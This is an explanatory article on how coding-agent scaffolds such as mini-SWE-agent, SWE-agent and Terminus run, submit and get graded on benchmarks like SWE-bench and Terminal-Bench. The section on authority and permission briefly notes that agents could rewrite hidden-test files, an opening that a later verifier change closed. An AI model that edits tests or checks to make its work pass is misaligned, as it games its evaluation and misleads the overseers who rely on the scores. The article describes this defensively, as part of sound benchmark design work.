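# Agent scaffolds for software engineering benchmarks: how tool design affects scores and authority

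## How a coding benchmark run works

A software engineering benchmark for AI agents is a set of programming tasks, each with an automatic check of whether the work succeeded. It nearly always scores a language model together with a scaffold, the program that turns the model into an agent. The scaffold, which many sources call a harness, sends the prompt, provides tools, runs the model's tool calls and determines when the run ends. The same model can score differently in two scaffolds. Its access to files, networks and outside computers can also differ greatly, because the scaffold's design determines that access.

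### Model, tool call, container, loop

A language model takes in text and produces text, so it cannot open a file or start a program itself. To act, it writes a tool call, a short structured request that names a tool and its arguments. For example, it might request a search command in a shell, the command line of an operating system (usually bash). The scaffold runs the command, adds the output to the conversation and calls the model again. One model call and the action that follows it make a step. The full record of one attempt, with prompts, replies, commands and outputs, is a trajectory. On benchmarks, the commands normally run in a container, an isolated file system and set of processes, so a careless deletion affects only a disposable copy.

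Most of these loops go back to a pattern that Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, described for question answering and simple text games. In their notation, an agent at step $t$ has a context

$$c_t = (o_1, a_1, \dots, o_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t)$$

made of observations $o$ and actions $a$, and it chooses its next action from a policy $\pi(a_t \mid c_t)$. Their change was to enlarge the set of possible actions $\mathcal{A}$ with the space of language $\mathcal{L}$, which gives $\hat{\mathcal{A}} = \mathcal{A} \cup \mathcal{L}$. An action drawn from $\mathcal{L}$ is a thought. It does nothing to the outside world and brings back no observation; it only joins the context, $c_{t+1} = (c_t, \hat{a}_t)$, where later steps can use it.

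In the first experiments, the agent used a Wikipedia interface with three actions (search, look up a string, and finish with an answer). Adding thoughts to actions raised accuracy from 25.7 to 27.4 percent on a question-answering test and from 58.9 to 60.9 percent on a fact-checking test. Coding scaffolds keep the same loop but change the actions, so the agent searches a code repository instead of Wikipedia and ends by submitting its work.

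### One task from issue to grade

Most coding benchmarks now share a task format that comes from *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023). Its tasks are drawn from the history of GitHub, where many software projects keep their code. Users report bugs there as "issues", and developers respond with "pull requests", which are proposed changes to the code. The researchers collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept those that maintainers had merged and that both resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests before and after each fix and kept only the candidates with at least one test that went from fail to pass, which left 2,294 tasks.

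One of them, django-11099, concerns the web framework Django and appears in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The issue reports that Django's username validator accepts names that end in a newline character. The agent starts with the text of the issue and a container holding Django as it stood at the base commit, the last saved state before the fix. It does not see the tests or the developers' solution.

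In a successful run, the agent might search the repository for the validator, find it in `validators.py`, and read the pattern that usernames have to match, `^[\w.@+-]+$`. In Python the closing `$` also matches just before a final newline, so the validator accepts usernames that end in one. The agent replaces `$` with `\Z`, which matches only at the very end of the text, in both places where the pattern occurs. It may try the new pattern on a few names before it submits. The scaffold then collects a patch, a text file listing the changes to the repository. The developers' reference fix changed the same two lines.

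A program called the verifier grades the patch by applying it and running two groups of hidden tests. The "fail-to-pass" tests fail on the old code and must pass on the new code. In this example, one would give the validator a name with a trailing newline and check that the validator rejects it. The "pass-to-pass" tests passed before the patch and must still pass, so they would catch a patch that rejected every name. Jimenez and colleagues report a median of 51 pass-to-pass tests per task. A patch that fails any test in either group earns no credit for the task. The pass rate is the share of tasks whose patches pass every test.

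The Django task is smaller than most. On average, a SWE-bench repository has about 3,000 files and 438,000 lines outside its tests, and the reference fix edits 33 lines. The 2023 experiments did not use an agent in today's sense. The prompt contained the retrieved files, and the model wrote the patch in a single reply. Claude 2 solved 1.96 percent of the tasks that way, and more than half of its patches could not be applied to the code.

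### Four benchmarks and their standing

**SWE-bench Verified** contains 500 of the original tasks. OpenAI and the SWE-bench team assembled it in 2024, after three software engineers had reviewed each of 1,699 candidates for clear descriptions and fair tests. Its scores became standard in model announcements, but OpenAI stopped reporting them in February 2026. Engineers had re-examined 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently over 64 runs, and found material flaws in 59.4 percent of them. In one, pylint-4551, the hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions, so a correct fix that uses a different name fails. OpenAI also found that every frontier model it tested could reproduce reference fixes or task wording for some tasks, which suggests the models had seen them in training.

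The 59.4 percent applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited, which were ones its model had trouble with. That is about 82 tasks, or 16 percent of the benchmark's 500, still well above the 5 to 10 percent that Brand and Denain (2025) estimated from a smaller manual check in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* Epoch AI now labels its *SWE-bench Verified* page "Flawed".

OpenAI recommended **SWE-Bench Pro** as the replacement. It has 1,865 tasks, 731 of them public, according to Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* page. The tasks are larger, with reference fixes that average 107 lines across four files, and people wrote a problem statement and a list of requirements for each. Frontier pass rates on the public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation in July 2026 in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. Its agent-assisted review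 had judged 200 of the 731 public tasks broken, and its human reviewers had judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30 percent were broken.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* is a repaired version of SWE-Bench Pro's public set. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) edited 391 of the original 731 tasks and dropped 89, leaving 642. Language models audited the tasks for defects, and 23 engineers spent 404 hours judging what the audits flagged. Where the hidden tests required something the instruction left out, the engineers added it to the instruction rather than changing the tests. A second engineer, who had not seen the original task or the reference fix, then had to solve the task from the revised instruction.

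One repaired task asks for a scanner of installed macOS applications. The tests expected the name `Sample`, but the instruction led agents to report `Sample.app`. No system had solved the task before the repair. Once the instruction said to remove the suffix, all five systems compared on the task solved it. Most of the dropped tasks couldn't be fixed this way. Of the 89 dropped, 33 had tests too weak to distinguish a finished solution from an incomplete one.

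The 480 is not a count of wrong grades. For 223 tasks, the only specific change was to grading files, often to stop a script from running a project's whole test suite when only a handful of tests counted. Fifteen of the reworded instructions fixed no defect.

On the cleaned set, Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's Claude Code scaffold solves 99.4 percent, all but four tasks. The weakest of the eleven systems in the main comparison solves 87.2 percent. On a subset of 51 hard tasks, the same systems score from 52.9 to 98.0 percent. V2 is therefore of little use for deciding which frontier system is best, but it is good for comparing scaffolds and costs because every task is solvable. The fixes are also older than the models, and Dan and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol cannot rule out memorised answers.

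**Terminal-Bench 2.1** tests the state in which the agent leaves the container, rather than a patch. Its 89 tasks cover machine learning, security and data science as well as software engineering, according to Terminal-Bench's *Benchmarks* page. Terminal-Bench (2026) released this version in May after repairing 28 tasks. Nine depended on something outside the container that had since changed, and eight set limits on computing resources that were too tight for at least one valid solution. In others, the instructions did not match the tests; one task asked for a PostgreSQL query but tested for Spark SQL. Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code scored 12.1 points higher on the repaired version, with no change to the model. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* page ranks GPT-6 Astra first, with 87.4 percent in OpenAI's Codex CLI scaffold, but marks the version as archived and lists versions 3.0, 4.0 and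 4.1 beside it.

### Why SWE-bench has a shell-only leaderboard

The general SWE-bench leaderboard accepts any system that produces a patch, from a plain loop to a program that generates several candidates and picks one. That is reasonable for someone choosing a product, but it makes models hard to compare. Brand and Denain cite GPT-4o, which solved 23 percent of SWE-bench Verified with the SWE-agent scaffold and 33.2 percent with the Agentless scaffold. If the two scores had come from different models, a reader would have taken the gap for a difference in ability.

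According to the SWE-bench website, the benchmark was meant from the start to measure models, and the "Bash Only" leaderboard exists for that reason. Every model there attempts the 500 Verified tasks in mini-SWE-agent, a scaffold whose only tool for acting on the environment is a command line. Because the scaffold is the same for every model, differences in scores should come from the models, apart from chance. The maintainers also state that they do not tune the setup to raise scores.

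The common scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, has changed once, however. Version 1 extracted commands from the model's text, while version 2 receives them as tool calls. Version 1 also set the randomness of the output to zero for models that allowed it, and version 2 does not. According to SWE-bench, results from the two versions are not necessarily comparable. A common scaffold also may not be neutral. Brand and Denain observe that developers optimise their models for some scaffolds more than others, so a ranking under bash alone could differ from one in which each model has the tools it trained with.

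### The parts in which scaffolds differ

Rombaut (2026), in *Inside the Scaffold*, read the source code of 13 open-source coding scaffolds and sorted their differences into 12 dimensions. He groups these into three layers: how the agent decides what to do next, how it interacts with code and machines, and how it manages memory, history and models. On most dimensions the scaffolds span a range, and the table gives an example from near each end.

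| Dimension | Simpler design | More elaborate design |
|---|---|---|
| **Control** | | |
| Loop strategy | Fixed sequence of stages, no feedback (Agentless) | Tree search over possible actions (Moatless Tools) |
| Who drives the loop | The user picks the files (Aider) | The model picks each action (9 of 13) |
| Control flow in code | A `while` loop | A compiled graph of states (Prometheus) |
| **Tools and environment** | | |
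| Tool set | None (Aider) or one (mini-SWE-agent) | 37 kinds of action (Moatless Tools) |
| Edit format | Shell commands (mini-SWE-agent) | 13 formats, matched to the model (Aider) |
| Tool discovery | Fixed at the start | Rebuilt before every model call (Codex CLI) |
| Finding relevant code | Text search | Graph database of the code (Prometheus) |
| Execution isolation | None, commands run on the user's machine (Gemini CLI) | Docker container (SWE-agent, OpenHands) |
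| **Resources** | | |
| Record of the run | Summaries overwrite old messages (Aider) | Permanent log of events (OpenHands) |
| Shortening a long history | None, the run crashes when full (mini-SWE-agent) | A model summarises, then checks for losses (Gemini CLI) |
| Choice of model | One throughout (mini-SWE-agent) | Seven-stage selection (Gemini CLI) |
| Memory between sessions | None | Background extraction from past runs (Codex CLI) |

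Seven of the 13 scaffolds use a ReAct loop as their main control structure, and 11 combine more than one kind of loop, for instance by adding a cycle of testing and repair. The number of tools is a slightly misleading guide to what an agent can do. In every scaffold where the model chooses the actions, it can read, search, edit and execute. With bash as its only tool, mini-SWE-agent supports all four, whereas the eight tools in AutoCodeRover's search phase can't change a file or run a command.

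Rombaut ran no benchmarks and does not say which designs score better. His sample also excludes closed products such as Claude Code. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven systems, notes that his dimensions cover only one aspect of safety, execution isolation, and omit the rules many scaffolds use to approve or refuse an action.

### Authority and permission

An agent's authority is everything it can bring about through the actions available to it, whether or not it has permission. Its permission covers what its instructions allow, or what a rule or a person approves.

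In SWE-Bench Pro, an agent's permission and authority differed. The instruction template used to tell the agent not to edit tests, but an agent with a shell still had the authority to rewrite any of them because nothing enforced the instruction. Dan and colleagues removed the line and changed the verifier, which now undoes changes to the test files before it runs the hidden tests. An agent can still rewrite a test in its container, but the rewritten test no longer counts towards its grade.

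## The single shell tool, step by step

An agent needs very little besides a shell to work on these benchmarks. The clearest example is mini-SWE-agent, the scaffold behind SWE-bench's bash-only leaderboard. Its developers, at Princeton and Stanford, had already built SWE-bench and a larger scaffold, SWE-agent, and wanted to know whether an agent a hundred times simpler would work nearly as well. *mini-swe-agent 2.3.0* (Lieret and Jimenez, 2026) describes the agent as about 100 lines of Python, plus a little more for calling the model and running commands.

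### The loop

Gulati (2025), in *Notes on mini-swe-agent*, reproduces the main loop of version 1. Simplified, it looks like this:

```
messages = [system_prompt, task_prompt]
steps, cost = 0, 0
while steps < step_limit and cost < cost_limit:
    reply, price = call_model(messages)
    steps, cost = steps + 1, cost + price
    messages.append(reply)
    commands = find_commands(reply)
    if len(commands) != 1:
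        messages.append(format_error)
        continue
    result = run_in_new_process(commands[0], time_limit)
    if result.starts_with(submission_marker):
        return "Submitted"
    messages.append(trim(result))
return "LimitsExceeded"
```

The first message, the system prompt, sets the format of the model's replies. The second contains the task, a suggested order of work (read the relevant files, reproduce the bug with a script, edit, run the script again, try edge cases, submit) and sample shell commands for creating, viewing and changing files. These samples replace the file viewer and editor that SWE-agent supplied as separate tools.

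After that, the scaffold adds messages to the list and never deletes or summarises any. The conversation keeps growing, but the saved trajectory is exactly what the model received, which makes a failed run fairly easy to debug.

The real code uses exceptions, which interrupt normal execution in Python. A malformed reply or a command that runs too long raises an exception whose text becomes the next message to the model, and the loop continues. Submitting the work or exceeding a limit raises a different kind of exception, which ends the run. In *Building a minimal AI agent from scratch*, Lieret, Jimenez and colleagues recommend sending every known error back to the model, in the hope that it will identify the problem and try something else.

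### From reply to command

In version 1, the model writes a short explanation and then a code block labelled as bash and fenced by lines of three backticks. A search pattern extracts the text between the fences as the command. This method works with any model that can follow the format.

The alternative is a tool call, where the scaffold sends the model a description of a function named `bash`. In EvalScope's *SWE-bench_Verified_Mini_Agentic*, which reimplements the setup for a 50-task subset, this description is short. The function takes a required string, `command`, and an optional time limit that defaults to 60 seconds. EvalScope uses tool calls by default and keeps the fenced block for models without function calling.

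Fences have a weakness that tool calls avoid. The tutorial's search pattern stops at the first closing fence, so if an agent tries to write a README that contains a fenced code sample, the pattern cuts the command off in the middle of the file.

Version 1 accepts a reply only if it contains exactly one block. Otherwise, the model gets a reminder with a correct example, and the failed attempt still uses a model call. The check doesn't limit the number of commands in the block. The prompt asks for a single command or commands joined by `&&` or `||`, but in a run that Gulati recorded on a number-sequence puzzle, one block created a Python file and ran it on the next line, and the scaffold executed both commands.

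Researchers who use mini-SWE-agent often change this rule. *Writing Bug Reports for Software Repair Agents* (2026) describes a setup in which each reply can contain several commands. *scBench* (2026), a benchmark for analysing gene-activity data, runs only the first block in a reply. In *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026), three malformed replies in a row end the agent's turn. Without a limit like this, a weak model could use up its whole budget on reminders.

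### Trimmed output and limits

The model gets back the command's return code, which is 0 for success, and its output, with error messages mixed in. Long output would quickly fill the conversation, so the scaffold cuts it. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) cuts any output longer than 10,000 characters to its first and last 5,000. This usually keeps the end of a test run, where the summary tends to be. If the model prints a long source file, it loses the middle and has to request those lines separately.

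A run also needs limits on steps, time or money, and these vary a lot between studies. *Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades* (2026) allows 250 steps on SWE-bench Verified and counts a run that goes over as unresolved. EvalScope has the same step limit. The other setups have different limits, partly because their tasks differ. In ProgramBench, for instance, an agent must rebuild a whole program from a compiled copy and its documentation.

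| Setup | Steps | Time per command | Time per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvalScope | 250 | 60 seconds (default) | – |
| Yang and colleagues | 1,000 | 3 minutes | 6 hours |
| *scBench* | 100 | 5 minutes | 10 minutes (default) |
| *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* | 120 per turn | 2 minutes | 40 minutes per turn |

The last setup also stops a turn at $5. Its researchers found that agents tended to spend the entire budget exploring the repository and submit nothing. They made only one change to the standard output template, adding a count of the commands used so far to every output.

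A high step limit may have little effect. On ProgramBench, average model calls per task ranged from 15 for GPT-5 mini to 475 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, well below the limit of 1,000. But a lower limit can account for many failures, as in *Writing Bug Reports for Software Repair Agents*, where 820 of 3,068 unsuccessful runs (27 percent) ended at the step limit.

### A new process for every command

To run a command on the user's own machine, mini-SWE-agent calls `subprocess.run`, a standard Python function that starts a program, waits for it to finish and returns the output. To run a command inside a container that is already running, it calls `docker exec`. Either way, the shell that ran the command closes before the model reads the result.

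Files survive from one command to the next because they are on disk, but anything held in the shell's memory is lost. If the agent changes directory with `cd`, its next command starts back in the original directory, and a variable set with `export` is gone. A background job may keep running in the container, but the next shell has no record of it, so the agent can't bring it to the foreground and has to follow it through a log file.

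The agent can easily work around most of this by putting `cd /path/to/project &&` in front of a command, or by writing variables to a file and loading them when needed. According to mini-SWE-agent's *FAQ*, some models, including Claude, add such prefixes without being told to. Lieret and colleagues suspect that the restriction even helps, because full paths leave a model with less to keep track of, but they offer no experiment to test this.

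The developers gave up a persistent shell after having problems with it. In a persistent session, the scaffold pastes each command into a shell that stays open and then has to detect when the command has finished. The developers tried watching process numbers and waiting for the prompt to reappear, and found every method unreliable. A bad command can also kill the shell, and the scaffold then has to recover. Interrupting a command can leave the shell in a state that garbles later output. `subprocess.run` avoids all three problems because the operating system reports when a process ends, and each command runs in a new process.

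The agent is also easy to move between machines. Replacing `subprocess.run` with `docker exec` takes it from a laptop into a container, and a researcher can start many containers at once. Each container needs only bash. However, the code for a particular container service still needs upkeep. For example, the cloud company Nebius warns in its documentation that the adapter for Nebius sandboxes in mini-SWE-agent 2.4.6 does not work with the company's new software kit.

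Only the container provides protection in this arrangement. Running each command in a new process does not limit what the command can reach, so an agent that runs commands through `subprocess.run` on a laptop can delete anything its user can delete.

### One bug fix in seven commands

EvalScope's sample task, django-11790, is small enough to follow from start to finish. Django's login form used to put a `maxlength` attribute on its username box, which stops a browser from accepting names that are too long. The issue reports that the attribute has disappeared. An agent that starts in `/testbed`, the directory with Django's code, could fix it like this:

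```bash
# 1. Find where the form sets its length limit
grep -n "max_length" django/contrib/auth/forms.py

# 2. Read the lines around it
nl -ba django/contrib/auth/forms.py | sed -n '185,198p'

# 3. Write a script that reproduces the bug, and run it
cat <<'EOF' > repro.py
import django
from django.conf import settings
settings.configure(SECRET_KEY="x", INSTALLED_APPS=[
    "django.contrib.auth", "django.contrib.contenttypes"])
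django.setup()
from django.contrib.auth.forms import AuthenticationForm
print("maxlength" in str(AuthenticationForm()["username"]))
EOF
python repro.py

# 4. Insert one line after line 194
sed -i "194a\        self.fields['username'].widget.attrs['maxlength'] = self.fields['username'].max_length" django/contrib/auth/forms.py

# 5. Look at the change and run the script again
git diff && python repro.py

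# 6. Run the project's own tests for these forms
cd tests && python runtests.py auth_tests.test_forms

# 7. Delete the script
rm repro.py
```

The search in command 1 leads to line 194, where the form copies the length limit from the user model to the username field. Command 2 shows that this happens after Django has created the field. Django writes `maxlength` into the HTML when it creates a field, so a limit set later never reaches the page.

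Command 3 uses a heredoc, a shell construction that writes everything up to a closing marker (here `EOF`) into a file. The script prints `False`, which confirms the bug. Command 4 uses `sed`, a command-line text editor, to insert a line that sets the attribute directly. In command 5 the script prints `True`. Django's developers fixed the bug the same way, except that they stored the limit in a variable first.

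The tests in command 6 also passed before the edit, because none of them checked the attribute. They can show that the new line broke nothing else, but only the agent's script provides evidence that the line fixed the bug. The hidden tests do check the attribute, including that it falls back to 254 when the user model sets no length.

Commands 6 and 7 also show the effect of running each command in a new process. Command 6 moves into the `tests` directory, but command 7 starts in `/testbed` again, where `rm repro.py` deletes the script. In a persistent session, the shell would still be in `tests`, and `rm repro.py` would fail. The agent then issues the submission command.

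### Where the design breaks

**Quoting.** Command 4 identifies the line by its number. An agent might instead search for the text of the line and replace it:

```bash
sed -i 's/self.fields['username'].max_length = /NEW TEXT/' django/contrib/auth/forms.py
```

This does nothing. The shell treats the quotation mark before `username` as the end of the quoted text and removes it, together with the one after the word, so `sed` receives `self.fields[username]`. In a `sed` pattern, square brackets mean "any one of these characters", and the pattern matches no line in the file. `sed` still returns code 0 and prints nothing, just as it would after a successful edit. An agent that skips `git diff` may not notice until a test fails.

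Heredocs can cause a similar problem. If the first `EOF` isn't in quotation marks, the shell replaces anything in the text that looks like a variable, such as `$name`, with the variable's value. The sample commands in mini-SWE-agent's prompt use the quoted form. The prompt also includes a warning that `sed -i` needs an extra empty argument on macOS.

**Interactive programs.** If an agent opens the text editor `vim`, the editor waits for keystrokes that the scaffold cannot send. The command runs until the time limit, and the model gets an error message. Lieret and colleagues use this as their example of a timeout from which the model has to recover. They prevent some other timeouts by setting environment variables in advance. For example, `PAGER=cat` makes programs print long text all at once instead of showing a page and waiting for a key. Other settings turn off progress bars.

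**Long builds.** Compiling a large project can take longer than the time limit for a single command, which is three minutes in the ProgramBench setup. An agent can instead start the build in the background, send its output to a file and check the file periodically. Redirecting the output is essential because, in the tutorial's code, a background job that still prints to the scaffold keeps the output channel open, and `subprocess.run` keeps waiting. Each check of the file also uses a step.

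### Sessions that stay open

SWE-agent keeps one shell running for the whole task. Directories and variables carry over between commands, so an agent can activate a project's Python environment once and keep using it. The 2024 paper *SWE-agent* argued that language models are a new kind of computer user and need an interface designed for them, and the open shell was part of a system with its own commands and settings.

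A persistent shell still needs a rule for slow commands. The one in *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (2026) returns control to the model after 10 seconds, and the model can then keep waiting or interrupt the command. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) describes a shell tool with instructions to run slow commands in the background and send their output to a file, as on ProgramBench. For Terminal-Bench, where commands take from a second to several minutes, a second version of the tool has the model set a time limit for each command. Long builds are therefore about as awkward here as in mini-SWE-agent, although the agent keeps its directory and variables while it waits.

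Terminus, the reference scaffold for Terminal-Bench (2025), gives the model a single tool, a session in tmux, a program that keeps a terminal open while other programs type into it and read its screen. Terminus uses the familiar loop. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026), which used the successor, Terminus 2, as its starting point, calls the loop "ReAct-style". According to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026), each reply is structured text containing an analysis of the situation, a plan, the commands to type and a statement of whether the task is complete.

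This solves the problem with `vim`, because programs behave differently when connected to a terminal and tmux provides an imitation of one, a pseudo-terminal. One tmux command sends the keys and another copies the resulting screen, so an agent sees what a person at the keyboard would see. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026), which measures how efficiently people and agents use full-screen terminal programs, also relies on a pseudo-terminal. Harbor's documentation for the successor, *Terminus-2*, lists scrolling through output, choosing from menus with the arrow keys and opening additional shells among the agent's abilities.

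Terminus gives up a clear result for each command. *Harness Self-Evolution for Long-Horizon Terminal Agents* (2026) describes how Terminus 2 sends the keystrokes for all the commands in a reply without waiting for any to finish, then reads the new text on the screen once at the end. It receives no return code, so the model has to judge from the screen whether a command succeeded, failed or is still running. The same difficulty led mini-SWE-agent's developers to drop the open shell. The agent can get the return code by typing `echo $?`, but only after the command has finished.

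Terminus also needs tmux inside the container. A wrapper for Terminus by Hazy Research, a Stanford group, installs tmux before each new session and allows up to 30 seconds for the installation. mini-SWE-agent has nothing to install, but it can't send keystrokes, such as arrow keys, to a running program. This rarely matters when repairing a Python library, but Terminal-Bench's tasks are broader, and some programs an agent might want to use there need live keyboard input.

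### Early scores

In mid-2025, when the project was a month old, SourcePulse's listing *mini-swe-agent* gave its score on SWE-bench as 65 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. By version 2.3.0, in May 2026, Lieret and Jimenez were reporting 74 percent on SWE-bench Verified with Gemini 3 Pro and claiming "more than 74 percent" for the scaffold in general. The tutorial describes 74 percent as only a few percent below the scores of highly optimised agents.

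The nine-point rise can't be attributed to the scaffold, because the later score comes from a different company's newer model. The developers reported both scores themselves, on a benchmark that OpenAI has since found to contain many faulty tasks.

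## The submission routine and what gets graded

A run ends when the agent submits its work, reaches a limit or hits an error the scaffold cannot recover from. SWE-bench and SWE-Bench Pro then grade a patch, while Terminal-Bench tests the container as the agent left it. Scaffolds differ in who prepares the patch and in whether an agent that never submits can still earn credit. These details can change a pass rate by several points even when the agents write the same code.

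### A marker line in the shell

In mini-SWE-agent, the agent submits through the same shell it uses for everything else. It prints a fixed line, `COMPLETE_TASK_AND_SUBMIT_FINAL_OUTPUT`, followed by the contents of the patch, as EvalScope describes in its version of the setup. For the login-form fix in django-11790, the last two commands could be:

```bash
git diff -- django/contrib/auth/forms.py > patch.txt
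echo COMPLETE_TASK_AND_SUBMIT_FINAL_OUTPUT && cat patch.txt
```

The first command writes the changes to a file, and the second prints the marker followed by the file's contents. When the scaffold finds the marker at the start of the output, it ends the run and keeps the rest as the patch. It checks for the marker before trimming long output, so a long patch isn't cut off.

This design needs no extra tool, but the agent has to collect its own work and can get that wrong. If it prints the marker without the file, the scaffold receives an empty patch, and the agent can't correct the mistake because the marker has already ended the run. If the agent runs its tests and prints the marker in one command, the test output comes first, and the version 1 loop does not recognise the submission. An agent that fixes the bug but reaches its step limit before printing the marker submits nothing.

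The patch can also be unusable. *Done, But Still Working* (Yang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) studied about 6,000 runs of eight open models, mostly in mini-SWE-agent, and found that many submitted patches did not apply to the original code. The official SWE-bench grader applies patches more leniently and could apply roughly half of these.

The researchers had also recorded the changes in the working directory, so they could compare them with the submitted patch. For Qwen3.6-27B, using the submitted patch wherever there was one lowered the pass rate by 6.1 points on one set of Django and SymPy tasks and raised it by 2.6 points on tasks from seven other repositories.

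### What `git diff` leaves out

Git distinguishes between the last commit, the working directory and the index, which holds the changes that the user has "staged" for the next commit with `git add`. Plain `git diff` compares the working directory with the index. It therefore misses any edit that the agent has already staged, and any new file that Git does not yet track. Other commands collect more:

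| Change made by the agent | `git diff` | `git diff HEAD` | `git add -A`, then `git diff --cached` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit to a tracked file | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The same edit after `git add` | No | Yes | Yes |
| New, untracked file | No | No | Yes, unless Git ignores it |
| Edit the agent has committed | No | No | No |
| Package or program outside the repository | No | No | No |

The last command in the table collects the most, including leftover files. If the agent in the Django example forgot to delete `repro.py`, the script would end up in the patch. Plain `git diff` would leave the script out, but it would also leave out any new module the fix needs, and the patched code would then fail on import. When a binary file changes, Git by default records only a note that the two versions differ, which it cannot apply as a patch.

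The scaffold has to compare the repository with the base commit to catch committed edits. In *Termination Lag*, Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026) do this after every step of a run. They build the patch in a temporary index to avoid disturbing anything the agent has staged.

Yang and colleagues originally scored their runs with plain `git diff`. In 107 runs, the agent's edits were staged, so this produced an empty patch. After the researchers corrected those runs, the pass rate of Gemma-4-31B rose from 35.8 to 42.8 percent. Qwen3.6-27B gained 3.2 points on the tasks from seven repositories.

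After the correction, a rule for ending runs early no longer passed its preregistered test for preserving quality. The researchers had checked their scores against the official SWE-bench grader, but the check could not reveal the error because both graders had received the same incomplete patches. The corrected scores still leave out new files, as well as staged edits in runs where the agent had staged only part of its work.

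### A separate submit tool

SWE-agent has its own submit command. In the default configuration, the first use leads to a review step, and the agent has to confirm before the run ends. Yang and colleagues trained an agent in this scaffold to submit earlier, and it confirmed at the review prompt in 145 of 156 runs. The training examples included confirmations, so an agent without this training might reconsider more often. SWE-agent also submits automatically after an error or an exceeded limit, so unfinished work can still be graded.

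Inspect, the evaluation framework of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), includes a standard agent with a `submit()` tool. According to UK AISI's *ReAct Agent*, models sometimes write that they will use a tool and then don't. With a submit tool, the scaffold can treat such a reply as an oversight. It then urges the model to continue, or to call `submit()` if it has finished.

A submit tool can carry an answer, such as the secret string that an agent has to find in a security exercise, or it can only signal that the work is done. UK AISI's *inspect_ai.agent* lists both options for people who take Inspect's tests by hand, who either give an explicit answer or leave files in the container for the scorer to examine. When the scorer examines files, the submit tool does not specify what counts as the work, and the problems with `git diff` apply again if the scorer uses a patch.

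Inspect also lets researchers allow more than the default single attempt. If they set `attempts=3`, the task's scorer grades each submission, and the agent can keep working after a wrong one and submit again. UK AISI argues that this often models real work well, since an engineer may try to fix a bug several times, using tests for feedback. On a coding benchmark, however, the scorer normally runs the hidden tests, so an agent with three attempts can learn that its patch failed them and try again. Its score is not comparable with that of an agent allowed one attempt, which gets no such feedback.

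The gain from a second attempt may be modest. Yang and colleagues found that when a task's first run failed, a second, independent run succeeded only 16 percent of the time. At that rate, a second run would add between five and six percentage points for a model that solves 65 percent of tasks. Inspect's retries differ because the agent keeps its conversation and is told its previous answer was wrong. This could help it find the error, or keep it working on a bad idea that a new run would have avoided.

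### No explicit submission

Some scaffolds end the run when the model replies without calling a tool. An adaptation of mini-SWE-agent in OpenJarvis does this, then takes a `git diff` of the working directory. Inspect's standard agent also stops at the first reply without a tool call if the researcher turns off the submit tool.

The agent no longer has to output a marker or write a patch file. But if the model replies with something like "Next I'll update the second file" and leaves out the command, the run ends and the scaffold collects a half-finished fix. The scaffold can't distinguish this reply from a final message without checking the text or querying the model.

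On Terminal-Bench, declaring a task complete in Terminus only ends the run. The tests examine the container itself, so new files, installed packages and changed binaries all count. Some tasks need this because they ask the agent to install or configure something, and a patch could not represent the result. But accidental changes count too. If an agent upgrades a package while looking for a bug and doesn't restore the old version, the tests run with the upgrade.

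### Submitting too early or too late

In all three designs, the agent decides when to stop, and it usually stops late. Cim and colleagues ran the hidden tests on every distinct patch that appeared during a run, without showing the agent the results. They tested five models, mostly in the OpenHands scaffold. In successful runs of Qwen3-Coder on SWE-bench Verified, the first correct patch appeared at a median of step 30, and the run ended at a median of step 48. For Laguna-XS.2, the medians were 38 and 95.

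Across those two models and two benchmarks, a median of 35 to 60 percent of the steps in a successful run came after the first correct patch. Qwen3-Coder's share was about the same in mini-SWE-agent (37 percent) as in OpenHands (35 percent). The agents spent roughly half or more of the extra steps on tests and other checks. In 1 to 8 percent of the runs that reached a correct patch, a later edit broke it and the agent finished with a broken version.

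An agent cannot know to stop at its first correct patch, because it doesn't see the hidden tests. Its own tests are a weak substitute. In the runs Yang and colleagues examined, the hidden tests failed in about 30 percent of the cases where the agent's tests had passed. If Qwen3.6-27B had submitted as soon as its own tests passed, its pass rate would have fallen by 5.4 points in SWE-agent and by up to 3.9 points in mini-SWE-agent. After that point, SWE-agent repaired 24 failing patches and broke 3 working ones.

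DeepSeek-V4-Flash would have gained 1.7 points by stopping earlier, because its later changes broke more patches than they repaired. The best moment to submit therefore depends on the model and the scaffold. Asking the agent whether to submit doesn't help much. When researchers asked Qwen3.6-27B at its first passing test, it chose to submit in 6 to 7 percent of 439 cases. When it chose to continue, the patch already passed the hidden tests 61 to 72 percent of the time.

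### Runs that reach the time limit

If an agent often has a correct patch well before it stops, a run that the scaffold cuts off may contain one too. Arjmandi (2026), in *Harness or Model?*, cancelled runs after 20 minutes and graded whatever patch was there. Of 81 graded runs that reached this limit, 22 passed. SWE-Bench Pro V2 allows about 50 minutes and also grades whatever patch is there at the limit. Of the 78 Gemini 3.8 Flash runs that reached it, 65 passed.

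| Model | Scaffold | Runs at the limit | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Agent SDK | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | deepagents | 32 | 11 |
| GPT-5.5 | deepagents | 7 | 4 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | deepagents | 12 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | deepagents | 29 | 5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (V2) | mini-SWE-agent | 78 | 65 |

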